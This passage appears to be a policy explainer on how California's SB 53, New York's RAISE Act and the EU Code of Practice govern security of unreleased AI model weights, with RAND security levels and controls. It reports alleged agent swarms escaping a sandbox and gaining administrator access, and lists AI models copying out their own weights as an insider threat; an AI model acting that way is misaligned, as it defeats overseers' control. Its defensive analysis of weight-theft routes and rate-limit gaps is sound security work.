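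Relying on a leak would be risky in any case. The files may be incomplete or become unavailable, and downloading them for testing could breach copyright or trade-secret law. A developer whose own model leaks could not use the leaked copy to exempt the original, because the original is not inferior to it, but might use it to exempt a smaller model from the same family. The leaked LLaMA and Miqu weights are now much too weak for any developer to use this way.

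### California and the abandoned export rule

SB 53 has no such exemption, so a large frontier developer's security description must cover even an unreleased frontier model that is weaker than K3.1 Pro in every respect. The developer can choose lighter security for such a model if it says so in its framework.

The United States briefly had a federal rule closer to the EU's. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a regulation that required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The American exemption lifted an export restriction, whereas the Code's lifts a duty to secure the weights. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced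 that it was rescinding the regulation, so no exporter had to prove that its model was less powerful than the best open-weight one.

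## Writing and keeping California's security description

Section 22757.12(a)(7) of California's Business and Professions Code, one line in a list of ten topics, requires a large frontier developer to describe its weight security. The developer chooses its own protections, but the rest of the act holds it to that choice, so it should draft the description as carefully as it would a contract.

### What paragraph (7) covers

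The framework must describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices" for its unreleased weights. The act does not define the term, but a practice is something the developer does, such as encrypting files, so a statement that the company takes security seriously does not describe one. Approval rules and staff vetting also count, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", according to the text in AGORA.

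It is less clear whether the description must cover physical security. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required administrative, technical and physical protections, and SB 53 has no such list. But an employee who walks out with the weights on a portable drive has transferred them, so a description that omits locks and cameras has an obvious gap.

The practices must guard against "unauthorized modification or transfer". The act doesn't specify who can authorise a transfer, so the answer depends on the developer's own rules. If a company lets any researcher copy weights to a laptop, doing so is an authorised transfer, even if the rule is reckless. A useful description names the people or roles that can approve a transfer.

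"Transfer" must include copying, since thieves rarely remove the original. It most likely also includes accidents, because the paragraph doesn't mention intent. An employee who uploads unreleased weights to a public folder by mistake has still transferred them without permission.

"Modification" covers tampering. One safeguard is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Altering even one bit of the file changes the hash. The developer records the hash of the version it tested and checks it against the file just before publishing. This catches changes made after testing, but it can't reveal a hidden behaviour trained into the model earlier.

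Paragraph (7) doesn't mention unauthorised access, although the act's definition of a critical safety incident does. An intruder who uses a stolen login to run an unreleased model on a developer's servers has neither changed nor moved the weights. A developer could leave that case out of its description but would gain little, since the same login may well let the intruder copy the files.

The last words, "internal or external parties", cover employees, contractors, cloud companies and outside hackers. Whether they cover AI agents is less certain, because "party" normally means a person or organisation, and paragraph (10) deals separately with models that get around oversight inside the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that swarms of the company's experimental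 agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A human insider with that access might be able to copy weights. A developer can avoid the question of whether agents are parties by applying its controls to every account, including those used by agents.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "unreleased model weights" is older than the statute. In July 2023, seven companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House, one of which was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Sixteen companies repeated those words in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Mistral and Zhipu were among them, so open-weight developers in the United States, Europe and China had all accepted the idea by then.

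SB 53 cites neither pledge, but its wording is too similar to theirs to be a coincidence, and its findings refer to frameworks that major developers had "already voluntarily established". The legislature dropped "proprietary", which matters for models that a company serves through an interface but never publishes. It also left out most of the detail in the White House text, under which companies were to limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The voluntary pledge was therefore more specific about security than the statute is, though no regulator could fine a company for breaking it.

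### How the description binds the developer

A large frontier developer must implement its framework and comply with it. If it publishes an approval rule but never builds the rule into its systems, it has failed to implement the framework. Bypassing the rule after building it in is a failure to comply.

The act requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year, but to update it only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore review the security section and decide that nothing needs changing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described this as a duty to update the framework every year, which is stricter than the act's wording.

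If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. Suppose a company drops its two-person approval rule on 1 March, exports weights on 2 March with one approval, and publishes the change on 30 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but the Attorney General could argue that the published rule was still binding on 2 March. The act doesn't settle this, so publishing the new text before changing the practice is safer.

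Developers can redact the published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company has good reason to hide where it stores its weights and what triggers its alarms, but it would struggle to justify hiding the existence of an approval rule, because knowing about the rule would hardly help a thief. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It most likely has to comply with the redacted passages too, since they are still part of the framework.

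The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer implements its framework. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to official documents. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. At the $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the AI Act allows a fine of up to €15 million for the same company. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and if a court treated 40 improper exports as 40 violations, the maximum would be $40 million. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk violates the act without facing its civil penalty.

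Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and violations inside a company are hard for that office to detect. The act therefore protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General. Staff who guard weights very likely qualify, because the whistleblower provisions define such incidents to include weight theft that causes loss of property. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

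### One engineer and one upload

Suppose a large frontier developer is two weeks from publishing the weights of a new frontier model. It has promised in its framework that no copy of unreleased weights will leave its systems without approval from two authorised employees. A hosting company needs the files early to serve the model on launch day. The company has signed a confidentiality agreement, and everyone involved expects it to receive the weights. An engineer uploads them without the second approval.

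If weights shared with a single partner still count as unreleased, the developer has most likely broken the law. The penalty clause doesn't require harm, intent or a wider leak, and the good-faith defence covers statements, not compliance. The developer could argue that it had a proper rule and one employee disobeyed it. That argument is much stronger if the engineer had to borrow a colleague's login than if the upload tool never required a second approval, because then the developer never implemented its promise. The penalty depends on severity and would probably be low, because the partner was the intended recipient and kept the files private. Any penalty would fall on the developer, not the engineer.

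The developer wouldn't have to report the upload as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt. But publishing the weights counts as deployment, and a large developer must then publish a transparency report that includes a summary of the steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. If the developer knows about the upload but writes that two people approved every export, it commits a second violation, and the maximum penalty rises to $2 million.

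If the framework had promised only "appropriate controls on exports", the Attorney General would have struggled to prove a breach. A developer that wants a firm rule can still allow for emergencies by writing an exception into the framework, such as letting one person send the weights if a second person reviews the transfer within 24 hours.

### What companies have promised

A promise is checkable if some record or event could show that the company broke it. The security promises in five companies' 2025 policies vary widely in how checkable they are. The policies are Google's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google's framework uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. All of these companies except Anthropic have published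 weights.

| Developer | What it promised for weights in 2025 | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A recommended RAND security level for each dangerous capability | Very little, since a recommendation isn't a commitment |
| Meta | For high-risk models, access for a core research team only, with protection against hacking | A list of who had access |
| Nvidia | For frontier-level models before deployment, access for essential staff only, with rigorous protocols | A list of who had access, but nothing for "rigorous" |
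| xAI | Security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated attacker that isn't a state | A successful theft by criminals |
| Anthropic | For its most capable models, protection against most attackers, but not against states or sophisticated insiders | A successful theft by an attacker it had promised to stop |

xAI's promise names no controls, so it looks weak, but it could be the most costly to break. It commits the company to a result, so if a criminal gang stole the weights, xAI couldn't defend itself by listing the precautions it had taken. Nvidia's promise about staff access can be checked on an ordinary day, with no theft needed, as long as the company has written down who counts as essential.

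Meta's policy applied its firmest protections to models Meta considered too dangerous to publish. For models it rated as moderate risk, which it could release, security depended on the release strategy. This leaves a gap for open releases, because paragraph (7) requires the developer of any covered model to describe how it protects the weights before release, even if it considers the model safe to publish.

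When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it described the most easily checked controls in the group, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It did so in an announcement and an accompanying report, not in the policy itself. A court might therefore decide that the duty to comply with the framework doesn't cover these controls, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still cover them.

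Companies revise these documents, so anyone testing compliance has to use the version in force on the day in question. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, as Constantin reported.

An early dispute over SB 53 shows why precise wording matters. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Nolan (2026) quoted a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A loosely worded export rule would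 give a developer the same defence, although this dispute wasn't about weights.

### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. The suit doesn't appear to include a claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the claims as unfair and deceptive business practices and public nuisance, with none under SB 53.

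Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 well. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards, and the act penalises both when they concern a large developer's framework. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had found that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the act's threshold for reporting an incident. But that threshold does not limit the separate duty to comply with a framework, so the Attorney General could still have sued over a breach of that duty.

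The available remedies may explain the choice. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. According to Vinyas, the remedies Bonta is seeking include an injunction, an order to fix the practices behind the nuisance, repayment of money and surrender of profits. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction that changed how it tests its models would matter far more than either sum. SB 53 doesn't prevent a suit under other laws, because its duties add to theirs.

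The suit also suggests that a company's security promises would be hard to check. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accused OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing his office's investigations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An investigator looking into an improper export would need internal access logs, which are much more sensitive.

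### Disclosure without a minimum standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has criticised SB 53 for setting no minimum standard. The act may even encourage vagueness, since a company that promises two-person approval takes on a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate controls" avoids.

The case for disclosure is that legislators would struggle to write good security rules for a technology that changes every few months. Once companies publish their practices, customers, researchers and rivals can compare them, and a company that weakens its security has to explain why in public. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as building on the "trust, but verify" approach recommended by a working group that Newsom had convened. The act's findings add that not all developers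 were reporting consistently and sufficiently, so even requiring every large developer to describe the same ten topics was an improvement.

Disclosure works best for promises that outsiders can check, and weight security is among the hardest to check. A researcher can test whether a published model refuses dangerous requests, but can't see who has access to an unpublished file. SB 53 doesn't require an audit of that access. According to WilmerHale, two California laws passed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised framework for independent AI audits. A developer could use an outside auditor to back up its claims. Disclosure would work better with an audit requirement, even if developers still chose their own controls.

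Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, said after the Hugging Face attack that Newsom's choice of the narrower bill had been a mistake, according to Pho. SB 1047's early cybersecurity requirement would have been more relevant to models still in testing than a transparency report at release.

Newsom has since moved some way towards more substantive rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. But SB 53 doesn't give any agency the power to set minimum security for weights, so a binding minimum would need authority from another law or a new act of the legislature.

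### New York's RAISE Act

New York started with a stricter bill and ended up with a law close to California's. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access to their models, including by sophisticated attackers. It also banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

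Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amended act drops the deployment ban and adopts California's model, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework that covers weight security, among other topics. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
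| Minimum level of weight security | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Dedicated oversight office | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), published in the San Francisco Public Press, described California's law as weakened by industry lobbying. New York then made many of the same concessions. A developer covered by both laws should largely be able to use one well-written security description for both states. The main practical difference is New York's oversight office, whose staff will have more time to read the frameworks than an Attorney General who must enforce all of state law.

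### The federal standards due in January 2027

Federal policy may soon affect what these descriptions contain. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All but Anthropic have published model weights. All six agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

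It is not yet clear whether those standards will cover model weights. Limits on who can copy a company's most valuable files are a natural subject for internal controls, but the standards could equally deal only with testing and management responsibilities. Even if they do cover weights, a company that fell short would be breaking only a voluntary commitment. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

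The federal standards could become binding on some developers in California even while they remain voluntary. Paragraph (1) requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, and a company that promises there to follow the federal standards must then do so under state law. That could include a federal minimum for weight security that neither government had required. The company would still have to write the California description, because SB 53 lets compliance with federal rules substitute only for its incident-reporting duties. If Congress made the standards law, the effect in California would depend on whether Congress also overrode state rules.

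## Setting and meeting a security goal under the EU code

California lets a developer choose its own protections and then holds it to them, but the EU Code of Practice gives signatories less freedom. Unless a stronger model is already available to download, a signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop, meet 25 security objectives, and explain to the AI Office how its measures achieve them. The Code's sixth commitment sets out the procedure, and an appendix lists the objectives with at least one suggested control for each. The official text is the Safety and Security chapter on the European Commission's page for the Code.

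### Naming the attackers

A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security measures are meant to withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The Code introduces this list with "including", which its glossary defines as setting a minimum, so no signatory can leave out the first two groups.

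Samwald and colleagues define the outside attacker in their glossary as a team roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The team has no existing access to the developer, but it does have major cyberattack infrastructure left over from other work. The €1 million covers only the operation itself, so it understates what the team can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) warns against pricing an attack by what its tools would cost to develop from scratch, such as $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a web browser. A capable group may already have such a flaw and can use it on several targets.

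The Code doesn't specify how reliably the measures must stop this team. If they stopped 95% of such operations and 20 teams tried independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.95^20). A famous model is likely to attract more attempts, so its developer should aim to stop a larger share of them than the developer of an obscure model.

The definition of "insider threats" includes disloyal staff, senior managers, spies who get themselves hired, AI models that copy out their own weights, and "accidental model leakage". Accidental leakage may be the most likely of these for an open-weight developer, because its staff routinely prepare weight files for upload, and one wrong setting on a download page could publish them weeks early. To meet the goal, the developer's security plan therefore has to cover such accidents as well as theft.

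The Code doesn't name governments, but a signatory whose model could help with serious cyberattacks would struggle to argue that no state would want it. An open-weight developer can reply that a foreign intelligence agency could wait for the release and download the model, but this doesn't rule out sabotage, since an agency might want to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that thousands of companies will install. The reply also fails if the developer might still cancel the release.

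A workable goal could be short. For example, a developer might commit to stopping the glossary's ten-person team, any one employee or contractor acting alone, its own AI agents, and accidental publication. It would then need to explain why it had left out states and groups of employees working together.

### RAND's levels and the draft that fixed one

The glossary's outside attacker comes almost word for word from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts and defined five classes of attacker, each with a matching security level. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

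| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, plus insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

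The SL3 figures for people, time and budget describe the outside group. An insider has far less money and expertise but already has access. SL4 adds attackers who have legal cover and can intercept communications, and these advantages matter at least as much as their larger budget.

Each level has a goal (the attackers it should stop) and a benchmark (the minimum measures that RAND's experts thought were needed to stop them). RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

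Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, required security to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It also committed signatories to meeting higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as its detailed measures specified. The final text, published four months later, sets no numbered level.

The final Code still requires signatories to defend against every attacker on the SL3 list. It defines outside attackers as SL3 does, except with amounts in euros instead of dollars, and it also requires defenses against insiders, the other group on the list.

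The final text did loosen other parts of the commitment. It replaced the explicit path to SL4 and SL5 with a reference to "other expected threat actors", which leaves the signatory to decide whether states count. The final appendix focuses on the weights, whereas the draft had also covered unreleased "associated assets", such as training code and algorithmic insights. The required level of security also changed from state-of-the-art to "adequate", though this matters less because a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

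The drafters' principles suggest why they removed the number. They wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy terms, keep the Code easy to update, and recognise other approaches that worked equally well. A level that RAND defined and could change fits those aims poorly. Companies might also have mistaken RAND's benchmark for a legal checklist. This explanation is an inference from the draft, and lobbying could also have contributed. More than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, gave input, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

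### Securing the company network

The appendix starts with the whole company network because attackers rarely begin at the machine that holds the weights. They more typically trick one employee, take over a laptop, and move from there to more valuable systems.

The appendix lists strong passwords and multi-factor authentication as ways to keep intruders off the network. With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password isn't enough to log in. The appendix also lists 802.1x, a standard that makes each device prove its identity before it can connect, and "zero trust", a design in which systems check every request, even those from inside the office. Another listed measure is a separate network for guests, so that a visitor's infected phone can't reach company machines.

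Email filters catch messages that try to trick staff into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Rules on removable media guard against infected USB devices, which are cheap and easy to disguise. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

Regular software updates close flaws that attackers already know about. A breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

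### Protecting every copy of the weights

The next part of the appendix covers the unreleased weights themselves, and the signatory must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores them. A long training run produces many saved versions, and an open-weight developer adds more when it prepares quantised copies and converts files for different software. A forgotten copy on a test server can be worth as much to a thief as the main one. RAND also points out that good security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists.

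The developer also needs controls on every device that stores weights, with alerts if somebody copies the weights to a device the developer doesn't manage, such as a personal laptop. The alerts detect careless copying as well as theft. They depend on the register, because a developer can't monitor copies it doesn't know about.

Encryption protects the files in storage and in transit. The Code calls for at least 256-bit security, which means about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to guess. An attacker will try to steal the key instead, so the Code suggests keeping it on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to protect keys. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hardware-based encryption of stored weights to reduce the risk of theft and tampering. Encryption works well against someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer, but it does nothing against someone whose login lets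 them open the file.

A computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Under the Code, it should do so only for legitimate uses and only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so that no readable copy stays on a disk.

That still leaves the weights readable while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, and works roughly as follows:

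1. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read.
2. The chip produces a signed report identifying the software inside that area.
3. The developer's key server compares the report with the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and runs the model there.

Confidential computing protects the weights from a dishonest administrator or an employee of the cloud company. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production use. The Code requires it only "as appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer that skips it should be able to explain why it isn't needed.

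Finally, only staff who need access to the data centre should be able to enter it, and the developer must arrange regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices. Otherwise, somebody could attach a small recording device to a server and bypass most of the software controls.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Most researchers need to run or fine-tune a model but don't need to copy its files. A developer can therefore give them a hardened interface, a program that accepts instructions and returns results without handing over the weights. The Code requires the developer to authorise each person and program with access, check those permissions at least every six months, and review the interface's code for flaws. The developer must also limit how many people can reach the weights without using a hardened interface.

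RAND's experts disagreed about how small that last group should be. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make the disagreement matter less, because they let researchers keep working without direct access to the files.

The Code also suggests limiting the rate at which data can leave the interface. The effect is easy to calculate:

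transfer time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At one gigabit per second, transferring the file takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the staff go home. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18.5 days.

| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
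|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

The second row assumes that the thief can quantise the weights before sending them, which takes some computing power inside the developer's network. The row also ignores the small overhead for the quantisation scales. A developer that based its security plan on the 18.5-day figure would expect to have four times as long to respond as it actually had.

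A limit on transfer speed only delays the theft unless someone notices the transfer. If the security team stops it after two days at 10 megabits per second, the thief has 216 gigabytes, which is 11% of the 16-bit file and 43% of the four-bit one. That usually isn't enough to run the model.

RAND described a heated debate over rate limits. Some experts considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Both can be right, depending on the system. A limit causes little disruption to a service that only returns text, because text is tiny compared with weights. At about four bytes per token, a 10-megabit-per-second connection carries roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 people to receive 50 each. But the limit has to apply to the servers' combined traffic. If a company gives each of 100 servers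 its own 10-megabit allowance, a thief who controls them all can again send one gigabit per second and copy the weights in 4.4 hours.

Open-weight developers have a further problem because they eventually have to send out the whole file. Uploading two terabytes at 10 megabits per second would take more than two weeks, so the developer needs a faster route for publication day. That route is the obvious one for a thief to use, and an employee could open it by mistake. The safest arrangement is probably to keep it closed until the approved release time and require two people to open it. The Code doesn't specifically require two-person approval, but a signatory may need it to meet its security goal.

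### Insiders, including AI models

The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who "might reasonably obtain" such access. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that manage permissions, such as an IT administrator who never works on the model. Background checks are meant to catch people who join to steal. They are much less useful against an honest employee who later becomes angry or short of money, so the Code also requires training staff to recognise and report insider threats.

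For AI models, which background checks can't screen, the suggested control is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the model can reach. Sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer whose agents write and run code should therefore keep the weights on separate systems that the agents' accounts can't access even if the sandbox fails.

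The last of these controls, checking training data for signs of tampering, is the most relevant to sabotage. RAND's report is less useful here because it covers only theft, copying and mimicry. A developer could follow RAND's benchmark fully and still publish a model that someone had altered.

### Testing whether the controls work

The appendix's final part lists ways to check whether the other measures work, including regular independent security reviews. The stated objective is external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team could argue that it doesn't need outsiders. The team may well be judging its own expertise, which makes this argument easy for the company to make.

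The signatory must also use red-teaming, in which specialists attack the company's systems with its permission. For a serious exercise, RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, as well as tests of what an insider could do. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, cover the company's public-facing systems, and a secure reporting channel lets anyone else report a problem.

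Integrity testing checks whether staff follow the rules under pressure. For example, a tester might pose as a senior manager and ask an engineer to send a weight file right away, without approval. Monitoring software on every network and device looks for suspicious activity, and a security team must be available to respond to its alerts.

Measured against RAND's benchmarks, the appendix is uneven:

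| Control in the Code's appendix | RAND level at which a similar measure first appears |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | SL1 |
| Tracking copies of the weights | SL2 |
| External reviews and bug bounties | SL2 |
| 802.1x network authentication | SL3 |
| Hardened interfaces to the weights | SL3 |
| Confidential computing | SL4 |
| Integrity testing of staff | SL4 |

The appendix includes some SL4 measures but omits several from SL3, such as approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, security requirements for suppliers, and two independent layers of protection. A signatory could therefore implement every measure in the appendix and still be vulnerable to the attackers named in its own Security Goal. The Code addresses this gap by requiring signatories to take appropriate measures to meet the goal, with the appendix as a minimum.

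### Replacing a control or phasing it in

Each entry in the appendix has an objective and a suggested way of achieving it. A signatory can replace the suggestion if, for instance, it doesn't suit the way the company is organised, but the replacement must achieve the same objective. A developer would probably find it easy to justify keeping its encryption keys in a hardware security module, a dedicated device for storing keys, instead of on a Trusted Platform Module. A developer that rents machines may be unable to inspect the data centre, but it could require the cloud company to do so and ask for the inspection records.

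The signatory can also phase in controls as a model becomes more capable, but an intruder can get in early and stay hidden. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups it calls persistent threats remain undetected for years. Suppose a developer expects its new model to overtake the best open model in week ten of training and plans to publish it in week twenty. The Code's security commitment would apply only for the ten weeks in between. But if the developer starts monitoring in week ten, it could miss an attacker who broke in during week two and is waiting for a model worth stealing.

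Some controls also take a long time to put in place. Confidential computing may require different hardware, for instance, whereas a company can introduce multi-factor authentication fairly quickly. RAND recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, but a company that needs to reach several levels within a few years should start on the slow controls early.

The paperwork deadlines also encourage early planning. A signatory must approve its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. It must give that notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold, so the framework is due at most six weeks after it learns this. For a planned run, that deadline could fall before training starts. The signatory must also approve the framework at least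 two weeks before releasing the model, so an unusually early release would make the deadline earlier.

The framework must include a high-level description of the security needed at each tier of risk and estimates of when the company's models will reach a higher tier. Those estimates can serve as a timetable for phasing in controls. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval.

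A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, including those from theft and unauthorised release. If its security is too weak for the model it is training, it must fix the problem before continuing.

### What the Model Report must contain

Before releasing a model, the signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. On security, the report must contain:

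- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the signatory has implemented
- an explanation of how they meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
- a justification for each replaced control.

It must also describe any new or substantially changed security measures planned for future models over the next six months, and include or link to any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

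This is much more detailed than the public description California requires, but most of it goes only to the regulator. The signatory publishes a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The reporting deadline suits private models better than open ones. The signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. If a developer first releases the model as a public download, its duty to secure the weights ends at the same time. The AI Office may therefore not see the full account of how the developer protected the weights until they no longer need protection.

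If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can even deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version straight away. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the detailed security section. The full report can still help the AI Office judge how the signatory will protect its next model, but the office would have to rely on the framework or ask for more information to check security while the weights are still private.

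### How close developers are, and what it costs them

Outsiders have little evidence about which security levels developers reach. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on some SL4 measures. The speaker stressed that no company had stated this publicly and that the talk covered only closed models. If the estimate is right, even well-funded companies were only approaching the level the Code now effectively sets as its minimum. Smaller open-weight developers are unlikely to be ahead of them.

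Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are a little more optimistic, writing that most leading developers might already have the measures in the lower levels and that level 3 is probably achievable within a normal corporate structure. Their report covers algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which are harder to protect than weights because they spread through conversations and documents. A company should therefore find the equivalent level for weights somewhat easier to reach.

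Both RAND reports describe the downsides of security mainly as lost convenience and productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two levels barely disrupt work, while level 3 adds noticeable constraints, including a formal insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers. Levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how the whole organisation operates and might need government help. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5 for weights.

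These burdens affect open-weight developers differently. Much of their appeal to researchers comes from working openly with universities and outside contributors, which SL3 makes harder until release. But unless they keep some models private, they don't need to maintain SL3 protection for years while millions of people use a model through an interface.

### Enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory that has written a Security Goal and recorded its reasons for each control can answer such questions largely from existing documents.

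The extra year that the AI Act allows for models released before August 2025 makes little difference to the security of older open-weight models, because their weights are already public. It matters more for older models whose weights companies have kept private.

The Code sets no numbered security level, so the AI Office must judge each Security Goal individually. It could reasonably accept one developer's goal that doesn't cover state attackers and reject the same goal from another developer whose model is much better at hacking. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The results could also affect companies outside the EU. CSET suggested in 2025 that the chapter might become a minimum standard that shapes practice worldwide.

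## How the LLaMA and Miqu weights got out

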